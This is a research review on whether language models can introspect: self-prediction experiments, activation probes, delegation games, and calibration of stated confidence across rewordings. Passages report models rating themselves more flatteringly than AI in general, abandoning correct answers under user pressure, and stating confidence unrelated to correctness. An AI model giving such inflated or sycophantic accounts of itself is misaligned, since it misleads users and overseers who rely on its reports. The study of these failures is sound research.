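Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, describe a person whose temperature is taken during sleep and who reads the thermometer on waking. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Their definition of introspection requires an AI system to learn about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

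The condition about computation matters because an outsider can measure almost anything about a model by running it enough times. An examiner who has tried 20 variants of a question already has a good estimate of the model's robustness on it. A self-report would still be useful if the model could give it in one short answer.

The usual test gives a model and an outsider the same evidence. Researchers record how a target model behaves, train both the target and a second model on that record, and have both predict what the target will do on new questions. If the target has information beyond the record, it should predict better. It could also do so because the second model is bad at prediction, so careful researchers repeat the comparison with the roles swapped.

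### Predicting its own output

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. Llama's predictions about itself were right 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was right 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. General skill at prediction can't explain this result, because each model did better than the other at predicting itself.

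Binder and colleagues also altered a model's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself. Its predictions tended to follow the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts from the record. But the models did poorly at predicting features of long outputs, and the training did not help them predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Predicting one character of an answer is also very different from predicting whether the answer is right.

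More recently, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same design and found no advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behavior and about each other's. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model itself. Both models are small, so this doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the models or on what they have to predict.

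Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may simply be bad at imitating the other. A better outsider would be a model nearly identical to the target. If that model's answers match the target's behavior as well as the target's own answers do, the target's answers are not evidence of private information.

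They tested 21 open models without any fine-tuning, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting point. In the first experiment, each item was a pair of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model's internal preference was

direct preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

so a model that finds the first sentence ten times as probable has a preference of about 2.3. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own.

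Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones, but a model predicted itself no better than a similar model did. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even on random strings of words where no choice was correct.

The adjustment for how similar two models' direct preferences are, used in part of this analysis, may be too harsh. A model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, the maximum, so a straight-line adjustment can set the expected result for that case too high. The simpler comparison, which avoids this problem, also showed no significant difference between a model and its near twins. A bigger limitation is that the questions were about English. A model can judge a sentence correctly from what it has read about grammar, without using its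 own probabilities, whereas Binder and colleagues asked directly about the model's output.

The thermometer paper tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models could tell if their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, was high or low. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then guessed the setting. The models nearly always guessed "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. Their guesses about themselves were no better than other models' guesses about them, and neither beat chance.

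This is good evidence against trusting a model's reports about its temperature, but weak evidence about whether it can report its own competence. Temperature acts after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the only trace it leaves is in the words already picked. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on the model's own calculations, so it has a better chance of having information about its recall that an outsider lacks.

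### Where two models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for that private information in the activations, without asking the model to assess itself. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations as it processed the question, and the others used the activations of outside models processing the same question. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each served as both target and outsider. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

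On the full datasets, probes on the target's own activations had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too alike for this comparison to work, since any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If an outsider's activations perfectly predicted its own success on the factual questions, they would also predict the target's success about 80% of the time, without containing any information about the target.

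They therefore scored the same trained probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. The table shows the AUC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. These results come from a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen 3 32B.

| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
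|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All eight advantages in the table on factual disagreements are statistically significant. Results were weaker and less consistent on Mintaka, and there was no advantage on mathematics.

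The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUC that the target's own probe closes:

share closed = (own AUC − best outside AUC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUC)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. This implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, so even the better probe was close to guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average raises Gemma's advantage to 0.081, the largest in the study, but its own probe still scores only about 0.56.

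The disagreement test may also exaggerate the advantage. During training, an outside probe learns to rely on signs that the outsider itself will succeed, because the target usually succeeds too. When the two models disagree, those signs predict the wrong outcome. The target's probe could then win partly because the outside probe's predictions are skewed, even if the target's activations held little private information. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the drop in the outside probes' performance shows the advantage is genuine, but misleading signs would also cause that drop. This explanation still requires some models to carry information about their own success, so the evidence for privileged access remains, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much privileged access any one model has.

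The pattern across layers fits with this information coming from memory. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, around where other work has found models retrieving facts about a subject. But much of the information the probes used was less private. When the researchers replaced each TriviaQA question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 75% of their above-chance performance, so familiarity with the things mentioned accounts for much of that performance.

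Ashuach and colleagues suggest that mathematical difficulty lies in the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. The timing of the probe could also explain the result. The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, when a model may already be retrieving a fact but has not yet written any working for a mathematical problem. If a model gains private information about its chances of success partway through a solution, this experiment would not detect it.

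### Games that reward knowing what you know

Private information in the activations is only useful if the model can act on it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses games rather than self-reports to test whether models can do this, because models are trained on so much human introspection that they can produce a convincing self-report without introspecting. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't describe their uncertainty but can decline a hard trial.

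In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which ones the teammate got right. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions outside the game. They were difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form.

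The main score is a partial correlation between the model's choice to answer and whether it had been right in the earlier test. It measures the relationship that remains after accounting for the question's topic or type, its length and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For science questions, the controls also included human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

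The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3, and few models had a significant correlation on all four sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained.

Correctness may understate what the models could detect, since a model can feel sure and still be wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the earlier test:

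entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A model that splits its probability evenly over four options has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. Choices in the game followed this measure of uncertainty more closely, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models apparently had some access to their own uncertainty, but it only moderately predicted whether their answers were right.

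Obvious features of the questions often influenced a model's decision to delegate at least as much as its own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, which would lower their score even if they had a good sense of what they knew.

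The most useful result on self-report comes from a side experiment in which Ackerman asked the models how confident they were. In most cases, their stated confidence was more closely related to the question's surface features, and less closely related to the models' entropy, than their choices in the game were. The models used information about themselves in the game that their stated confidence reflected less well.

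A model might answer rather than delegate because it has already started composing a strong candidate answer, not because it has assessed anything. When Ackerman had models choose whether to delegate before answering, the effect shrank but generally remained. The controls are weaker because they don't include how other models did on the same questions. Some of what looks like self-knowledge could be a sense of difficulty that all models share and that question length and topic don't capture.

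The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question again, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and must choose a different one without seeing what it chose before. Because a new prompt can change an answer by itself, Ackerman also ran a neutral version that said the previous response had been lost. The score is

normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) ÷ (1 − neutral change rate)

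If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game, its lift is 0.5, which is about the highest any model achieved.

A model could also raise its change rate by picking at random or choosing something implausible, so Ackerman checked which answers the models switched to. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same games, reports that for four models, between 43.5% and 73.1% of changed answers went to the option the model had originally ranked second. Picking evenly among the other three options would give one third. In the later paper, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that the alternative strategies couldn't explain. The game shows that these models can use their own ranking of the options, but it doesn't show how deeply they understand the question.

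### Asking about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) include the comparison with other models that Ackerman's controls lack. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations of competence and of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the capability evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and a model's rate is its accuracy on 20 questions. They had each model predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured results. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

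Of the nine evaluations, the sycophancy evaluation comes closest to testing depth. It counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The user's insistence is much like the misleading contexts that Xu and colleagues used.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean of nine evaluations | Capability | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
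| Model asked about AI in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 | +0.37 |
| Model asked about AI in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 | +0.43 |
| Other models' measured results | +0.53 | +0.83 | +0.67 |

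The models' predictions of where they would do well or badly were almost useless when they saw only a description. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking a model about AI in general then worked about as well as asking it about itself. The averaged answers of other models about themselves worked better still, although averaging gives the group an advantage because it reduces noise. In a fairer comparison of one model at a time, a model's answers about capability correlated +0.43 with its own results and +0.40 with those of other models.

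The capability result looks damning for self-knowledge, but there was very little self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* were 0.83 and *c* were 0.85, the share would be about 0.05. Their estimate for capability is about 0.04, so the models found nearly the same subjects hard. A model with perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities could hardly have beaten the average of its peers. For someone who wants to know which subjects a new model is weak in, the practical advice is to look up how similar models scored.

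Blandfort and Pawar point out another reason that capability is an awkward test of introspection. To predict its accuracy, a model has to anticipate its answer and judge whether that answer is correct. Access to its internal states helps with the first task but can't supply the correct answer.

The null result is more informative where models differ. On some of the evaluations of AI agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-prediction was still weak. In those tests the model saw only the opening of a long interaction, so it may have failed to predict what would happen later. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made from the exact questions added a little to what other models' results already showed, with a partial correlation of +0.12. Sycophancy contributed to this, at +0.21, a small sign that models may have some information that outsiders lack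 about which answers they will give up. Blandfort and Pawar had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models shown only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. On capability, they rated their own accuracy 7 points higher than that of AI in general. A model asked how well it understands chemistry may therefore rate itself slightly higher than it would rate models in general.

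Newer models did not clearly do better. The self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Training a model on its own record

If models lack this knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Following Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models became better at predicting their behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. For example, a model might get 60% of chemistry questions right and learn to report 60%. If the training lowers its accuracy to 50%, its report is 10 points too high. Developers would have to measure its accuracy again and possibly retrain it, with no guarantee that its reported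 and actual accuracy would converge.

The gains were also narrow. Training on overall rates improved the models' reports of those rates, but not their predictions when they saw the exact questions. Training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts, but not about general tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation could explain why their results differ from those in *Looking Inward*. When a model predicts the second character of its answer, its calculation on that prompt may already contain the information it needs, so training only has to connect that information to the report. The prediction can then change when the model's behaviour does. An accuracy rate in chemistry is measured across many prompts, so no single calculation contains it. The model can memorise a number for it, but that number will not update when the model changes. Blandfort and Pawar offer this as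 an interpretation and did not test the mechanism.

Robustness falls between these two cases. It applies to a single question, so the model's activations might contain some sign of it when the model reads that question. But it also depends on how often the model succeeds on variants it has not seen, and if the model memorised the original wording, its activations may contain nothing that indicates how it would do on those variants.

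### Subjects, questions and variants

Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from whether they assess competence by subject or by single question. Models agree almost completely about which subjects are hard, but any two of the models that Ashuach and colleagues tested differed on about a fifth of individual factual questions. Estimates by subject, like those in *LADDER*, are therefore a poor test of privileged access, since a model can do well by knowing what other models find difficult. Single questions leave more room for privileged access, and they are the source of the positive evidence about competence, both in the activations and in Ackerman's games.

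That evidence also suggests that a model's information about itself can affect its output without appearing as self-knowledge. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's preliminary tests, models saw exam questions and predicted how another named model would score. Their predictions correlated +0.28 with their own results and only +0.21 with the named model's results. Reading a question seems to give a model some sense of whether it can answer, which then affects its predictions for any model. The effect may be small, because models' advantage in predicting their own results on this evaluation mostly disappeared in the final test. But it would help explain why asking about "you" and about "AI in general" produces such similar answers.

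None of these experiments compared a model with an outsider at predicting the model's robustness on individual questions. Such a test would need questions that two models both answer correctly in the original wording but understand to different depths. For example, the first model might have a robustness of 0.90 on question A and 0.45 on question B, and the second the reverse. Predictions based only on the questions' general difficulty would be the same for both models, so over many such questions they would do no better than chance at identifying which model understood each question more deeply. If the models' own reports did better, general difficulty could not explain why.

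## Whether stated confidence follows robustness

Even without an outsider for comparison, we can check whether a model states lower confidence where its understanding is fragile. The model in the earlier example answers both A and B correctly, but it answers 90% of A's variants correctly and only 45% of B's. If it states lower confidence for B, its confidence carries some information about depth, even if a generic baseline would have predicted the same thing.

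Stated confidence is steady if it stays the same when only the wording changes, and informative if it differs between cases where the model's chances of success differ. A model that states 0.95 for every question in every wording is steady but uninformative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found something close to this in an on-device model. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, and about 68% of its factual answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of 80 or more. The AUC of stated confidence was between 0.47 and 0.52 for every model in the comparison, where 0.5 is chance.

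A model's confidence in a particular answer should fall on the variants of B that it gets wrong, but its reported depth of understanding should stay at about 0.45 whichever variant the user asks. Both numbers should be lower on average for B than for A.

### When only the wording changes

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using short factual questions. They put each question under ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words", and never reworded the question itself. Their score for steadiness, which they call robustness although it concerns the confidence and not the answers, is

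steadiness = 1 − average over questions of SD(confidence under each instruction)

where SD is the standard deviation. If a model states 0.9 under half the instructions and 0.7 under the other half, the SD is 0.1 and the question scores 0.9. The lowest possible score is 0.5, for confidence split evenly between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. A similar score, stability, covers sampled answers that mean the same thing.

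Sensitivity measures whether confidence changes when the answer does. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The score is the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, minus the average gap within the largest group. If nine answers are "Paris", each with a confidence of 0.9, and one is "Lyon" with 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5.

The table shows averages over the models for four of the methods. The first figure in each cell is for SciQ, a set of science questions, and the second is for PopQA, a harder set that includes many obscure subjects.

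| Method | Steadiness | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| P(IK) | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
| Probe on the finished answer | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.88 |

Stated confidence was the steadiest of the four and the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

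The steadiness of stated confidence depends on which prompt changes. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 0.986 when the instruction for answering changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. The test's design nearly guaranteed the higher score because, as Xia and colleagues suggest, the model usually received nearly the same request about the same answer. For the lower score, they asked for a probability, a certainty or a confidence on various numerical scales, or for a phrase between "Almost No Chance" and "Almost Certain". A score of 0.913 means an average SD of 0.087, as if the model stated 0.95 half the time and about 0.78 the other half. Converting phrases into numbers accounts for some of this variation. "Almost Certain" counts as 0.95, so a model that always chose that phrase when asked for one and stated 1.0 when asked for a number would lose about 0.02 even if its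 confidence hadn't changed.

The steadiness score also leaves out the cases that matter most for depth, because it uses only the instructions under which the model's answer matched its first one. On average, 64% of the instructions qualified on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA, so rewording the instruction often changed the answer. Lower confidence on those questions would have been a useful warning, but the score doesn't measure it.

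Stated confidence also sometimes varies widely on a single question, despite the high averages. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but stated a confidence of 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five.

### Confidence in the question and confidence in the answer

A confidence estimate that ignores the answer can still score well on the usual measures. Xia and colleagues simulated questions of random difficulty, where the probability of a correct answer was one minus the difficulty. An estimator that used only the difficulty had almost no calibration error and an AUC of 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero. P(IK) is similar because it uses only the question, and its AUC on PopQA was 0.82.

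A report of depth shouldn't depend on which answer to B the model sampled, so zero sensitivity isn't a fault. But the report must differ between questions, and stated confidence did this poorly. The AUC figures are only indirect evidence about depth because they concern answers to one wording. Still, stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so it seems unlikely to separate robust right answers from fragile ones.

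Low sensitivity is a fault in a model's confidence in a particular answer, but sensitivity measures only how much the stated confidence changes, not whether it changes in the right direction. When asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 70B received a perfect sensitivity score for stating a confidence of 1 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 in the right one, "Concave".

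P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.347 when one group of answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.231 when both were right or both wrong. The figures for stated confidence were 0.089 and 0.084, so it hardly varied with whether the answer was correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation: it identified components inside the models that set the stated number according to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is true.

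Changing how the prompt asks for confidence doesn't seem to help much. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error 0.286 to 0.582 higher than token probabilities did on a hard ten-option exam, and it remained worse for every model when the prompt asked for a percentage. These models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, so well-calibrated confidence would have been low on average.

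### Who gave the answer

Confidence changes much more when the apparent author of the answer changes. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models an exam question with an answer placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Six open models were more confident in the same answers when they appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with a stated percentage and 26.8 with a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, with models more confident in the user's answer.

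The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had given it, which improved calibration. But in their main experiment, they asked for the model's confidence in each of four options, only one of which was correct, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and 135–243% when they appeared to be the user's. Because confidence was too high in both cases, almost anything that lowered it would have improved calibration.

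The recommended framing also improved calibration on open-ended questions, so the effect isn't limited to multiple choice. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration and average confidence, not ranking. A model that lowered its stated confidence by 20 points on every answer would seem less confident but would still state the same confidence for A and B.

### Tasks a model calls feasible

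If confidence is informative, it should fall when success doesn't carry over to a new case. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) tested this by having models judge altered versions of their own tasks. Each of four models wrote 34 tasks in each of four fields and confirmed, in a separate prompt, that it could do them. The researchers then made three altered versions of each task, or 408 per model. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced the technical terms, Google Translate translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered the lists. Each model then either called each altered task feasible and solved it, or called it infeasible and explained why.

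Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered versions of its own tasks, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each. Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorised solutions inflated the models' confidence in the original tasks. The abstract of the published version, Kale's *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), repeats this conclusion.

The experiment doesn't measure memorisation, however. The models wrote the tasks on the spot, and the researchers did not check whether the training data contained similar ones. They also did not score the solutions, so a rejection rate of 79% could reflect good or bad self-knowledge. A model that rejects an altered task has judged its limits well if it would have failed the task, but has underestimated itself if it would have solved it.

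The rejections have at least three other possible explanations, and the most troublesome is that the alterations may have damaged the tasks. Suppose a task gives three probabilities, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If the program raises the first and last by 15% and lowers the middle one by 15%, they add up to 1.06, and the model would be right to call the task infeasible. The researchers spot-checked 10% of the altered tasks while they refined the procedure, so many such errors could have gone unnoticed.

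The original and altered tasks also came with different prompts. The prompt used to confirm the original tasks described each as "a simple task" and asked only for a verdict. The prompt for the altered tasks told the model that it had a strong understanding of its boundaries, and asked for a solution as well. Running the original tasks with the second prompt would have shown how many rejections came from the change of prompt alone.

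Finally, the models were told to write tasks "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", where small changes matter most, and the procedure kept only the tasks that the model approved. If a model approves 60% of tasks at this level of difficulty, more or less at random, it will reject 40% of equally hard alterations even if memory plays no part, though it approved every original that was kept. This alone can't explain Mistral's 96% rejection rate in science, but it could explain much of Claude's 46%.

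*MMBench-Live* (2026) looks for memorisation more carefully, using PaCoST, a test that assumes a model will be more confident on a question it has memorised than on a paraphrase of it. This gap in confidence was smaller on a newly built set of questions about images than on the older set it updates. The paper only compares the two sets and does not claim that either is free of memorised questions.

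### Checking the inconsistency scores

Kale and Nadadur report a second score, which measures how often a model's verdicts disagree across the six pairs in a set of four tasks (the original and its three altered versions). The model has always accepted the original, so the number of altered versions it rejects determines the set's score.

| Altered versions rejected | Rejection rate | Pairs that disagree | Inconsistency |
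|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

In every row, inconsistency is at least half the rejection rate, so the same must be true of the averages. These are the published figures, with the rejection rate first and inconsistency second.

| Model | All fields | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine |
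|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.46 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.36 |

Mistral's rejection rate of 0.96 in science implies an inconsistency of at least half that, 0.48, but the paper reports 0.34. Inconsistency can be at most 1.5 times the rejection rate, so Claude's rejection rate of 0.31 in technology implies an inconsistency of at most about 0.47, but the paper reports 0.48.

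Claude's overall score is also impossible. Each field has the same number of tasks, so the overall figure should be the plain average:

(0.42 + 0.48 + 0.40 + 0.36) ÷ 4 = 0.415

The reported average of 0.32 is lower than all four of the numbers being averaged. Mistral's overall score should be about 0.42, not 0.35. The overall rejection rates do match their averages, so the errors seem confined to the inconsistency scores. After correction, Mistral and Claude would still be more consistent than the other two models, but by a smaller margin.

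The score would be hard to interpret even without the errors. A model that rejects all three altered versions gets 0.50, which is better than the 0.67 for a model that rejects two.

### When an altered question goes wrong

Studies that record both confidence and correctness give more direct evidence, but they disagree. In *Caliper* (2026), five small open models answered causal-reasoning questions before and after an alteration. On questions about the effect of an intervention, confidence fell two to five times as much when the alteration turned a right answer wrong as when the answer stayed right. For Qwen2.5-14B, the drops were 0.135 and 0.025. The difference is informative, but a model that started at 0.90 would still have a confidence of about 0.77 on answers that were all wrong.

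*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the reverse when models took a graduate economics exam. Adding a red herring didn't change any problem or its solution, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the models gave their wrong answers with full, coherent derivations and greater confidence. The results may differ because a red herring gives the model a plausible wrong method to follow, so nothing seems to be missing.

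Models can also report nearly the same confidence after a user pressures them into changing an answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text and found that three identical assertions could lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna gave in at an adjusted rate of 61 percentage points, yet its average confidence rose by 0.033. No model's average confidence changed by more than 0.079 in any condition. Users therefore can't tell from the stated confidence how easily a model abandoned its earlier answer, although a persuaded model may reasonably be confident in its new one.

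A model's confidence on the original wording would be more useful if it could predict such failures. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested this in image-reading models, using answer probabilities under the ordinary prompt instead of stated confidence. These probabilities predicted success on altered prompts well for some models, but for Vision-R1 the AUC on one kind of alteration was 0.565, close to chance. The models whose confidence was most predictive also tended to ignore misleading reasoning in the prompt. The paper suggests that they do so by detaching the answer from the surrounding reasoning, so they may not be recognizing that the reasoning is wrong.

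### Self-reports and consistency across reformulations

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected self-reports alongside consistency, a behavioural measure close to robustness. They took 500 competition maths problems from each of two sets, HARP and E2H-AMC, and rewrote each problem in seven ways, for instance as a dialogue or in Chinese. Consistency is the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers to a problem that agree.

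Qwen3-8B solved one HARP problem in its original wording. On the seven reformulations, it gave the right answer twice and the same wrong answer three times, and twice gave no answer that the researchers' program could extract. Of the 21 possible pairs of answers, one pair of right answers and three pairs of wrong answers match, so consistency is 4 ÷ 21, or 0.19. Leaving out the missing answers would reduce the number of pairs to 10 and raise consistency to 0.40, so the measure partly reflects formatting. On another problem, the model got the original wrong and all seven reformulations right. Testing a single wording can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

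The researchers also told the models to rate the problem's difficulty, state their probability of solving it, or choose a phrase for how sure they were, without solving it. They then correlated each signal with the share of other models that failed the problem.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across reformulations | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stated probability of failing | 0.39 | 0.29 |
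| Uncertainty in words | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Average token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the signals don't all cover the same models. Inconsistency remained informative on problems that the model had solved in their original wording, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55, so it can distinguish between correct answers, as any measure of depth must. Like Neighbor-Consistency Belief, it takes a lot of computation, since it requires seven full solutions per problem, while a self-report requires a few words.

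But these results don't show whether models report more uncertainty where their own answers are less consistent, because Bao and colleagues compared each signal with other models' failures, not with the other signals. On HARP, stated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.39 with those failures, and inconsistency had a correlation of 0.53. If both figures came from one model, the correlation between the two signals could be anything from −0.58 to 0.99. The answers needed to calculate that correlation already exist for at least some of the models.

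Other models' failures are also an odd test of self-knowledge, because a signal can do well by tracking what every model finds hard, as a generic baseline would. This may be why self-rated difficulty did better than either report of the model's own uncertainty. The difficulty prompt asked how hard the problem was "for a strong AI model", which is almost exactly what the researchers compared the ratings with.

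### Knowing how much there is to recall

A model might also know how much it knows about a topic, regardless of its confidence in single answers. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented diaries, which no model could have seen before. Each diarist had between one and eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers fine-tuned small models, of at most about three billion parameters, on the diaries and on examples of the task, which was to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. They then tested the models on diarists who were not in those examples. An answer counted as correct only if it gave every entry and no others, without errors.

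With 32,000 diarists, a 125-million-parameter OPT model got 91.9% right, the smallest Pythia model 21.6% and the smallest Flan-T5 model 13.1%. The eight possible numbers of entries were equally common, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The Flan-T5 score is about what we would expect from a model that can recall the entries but not how many there are. Larger models did better in all three families, although Flan-T5 improved only with the largest sets of diaries.

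Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know. Their experiment shows that the models can stop recalling diary entries in the right place, which may be a weaker ability. The models never had to say how many entries there were before they began. When the researchers supplied the first and third entries of a diary, the models continued with the fourth, so each entry may prompt the next until the last one prompts the end. The experiment would test self-report if the models had to state the number of entries first and the researchers compared it with what the models then recalled.

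The researchers acknowledge that even a correct number would measure the amount of knowledge, not its depth. A model can get full marks by reciting all eight of Tom's entries word for word, even if it cannot correctly answer whether he usually writes in the morning.

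## Training models to state their uncertainty

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Kadavath and colleagues did an early version with P(IK), and newer methods have the model write its confidence as part of the answer. Most of these newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. The reward therefore determines what the model learns to report.

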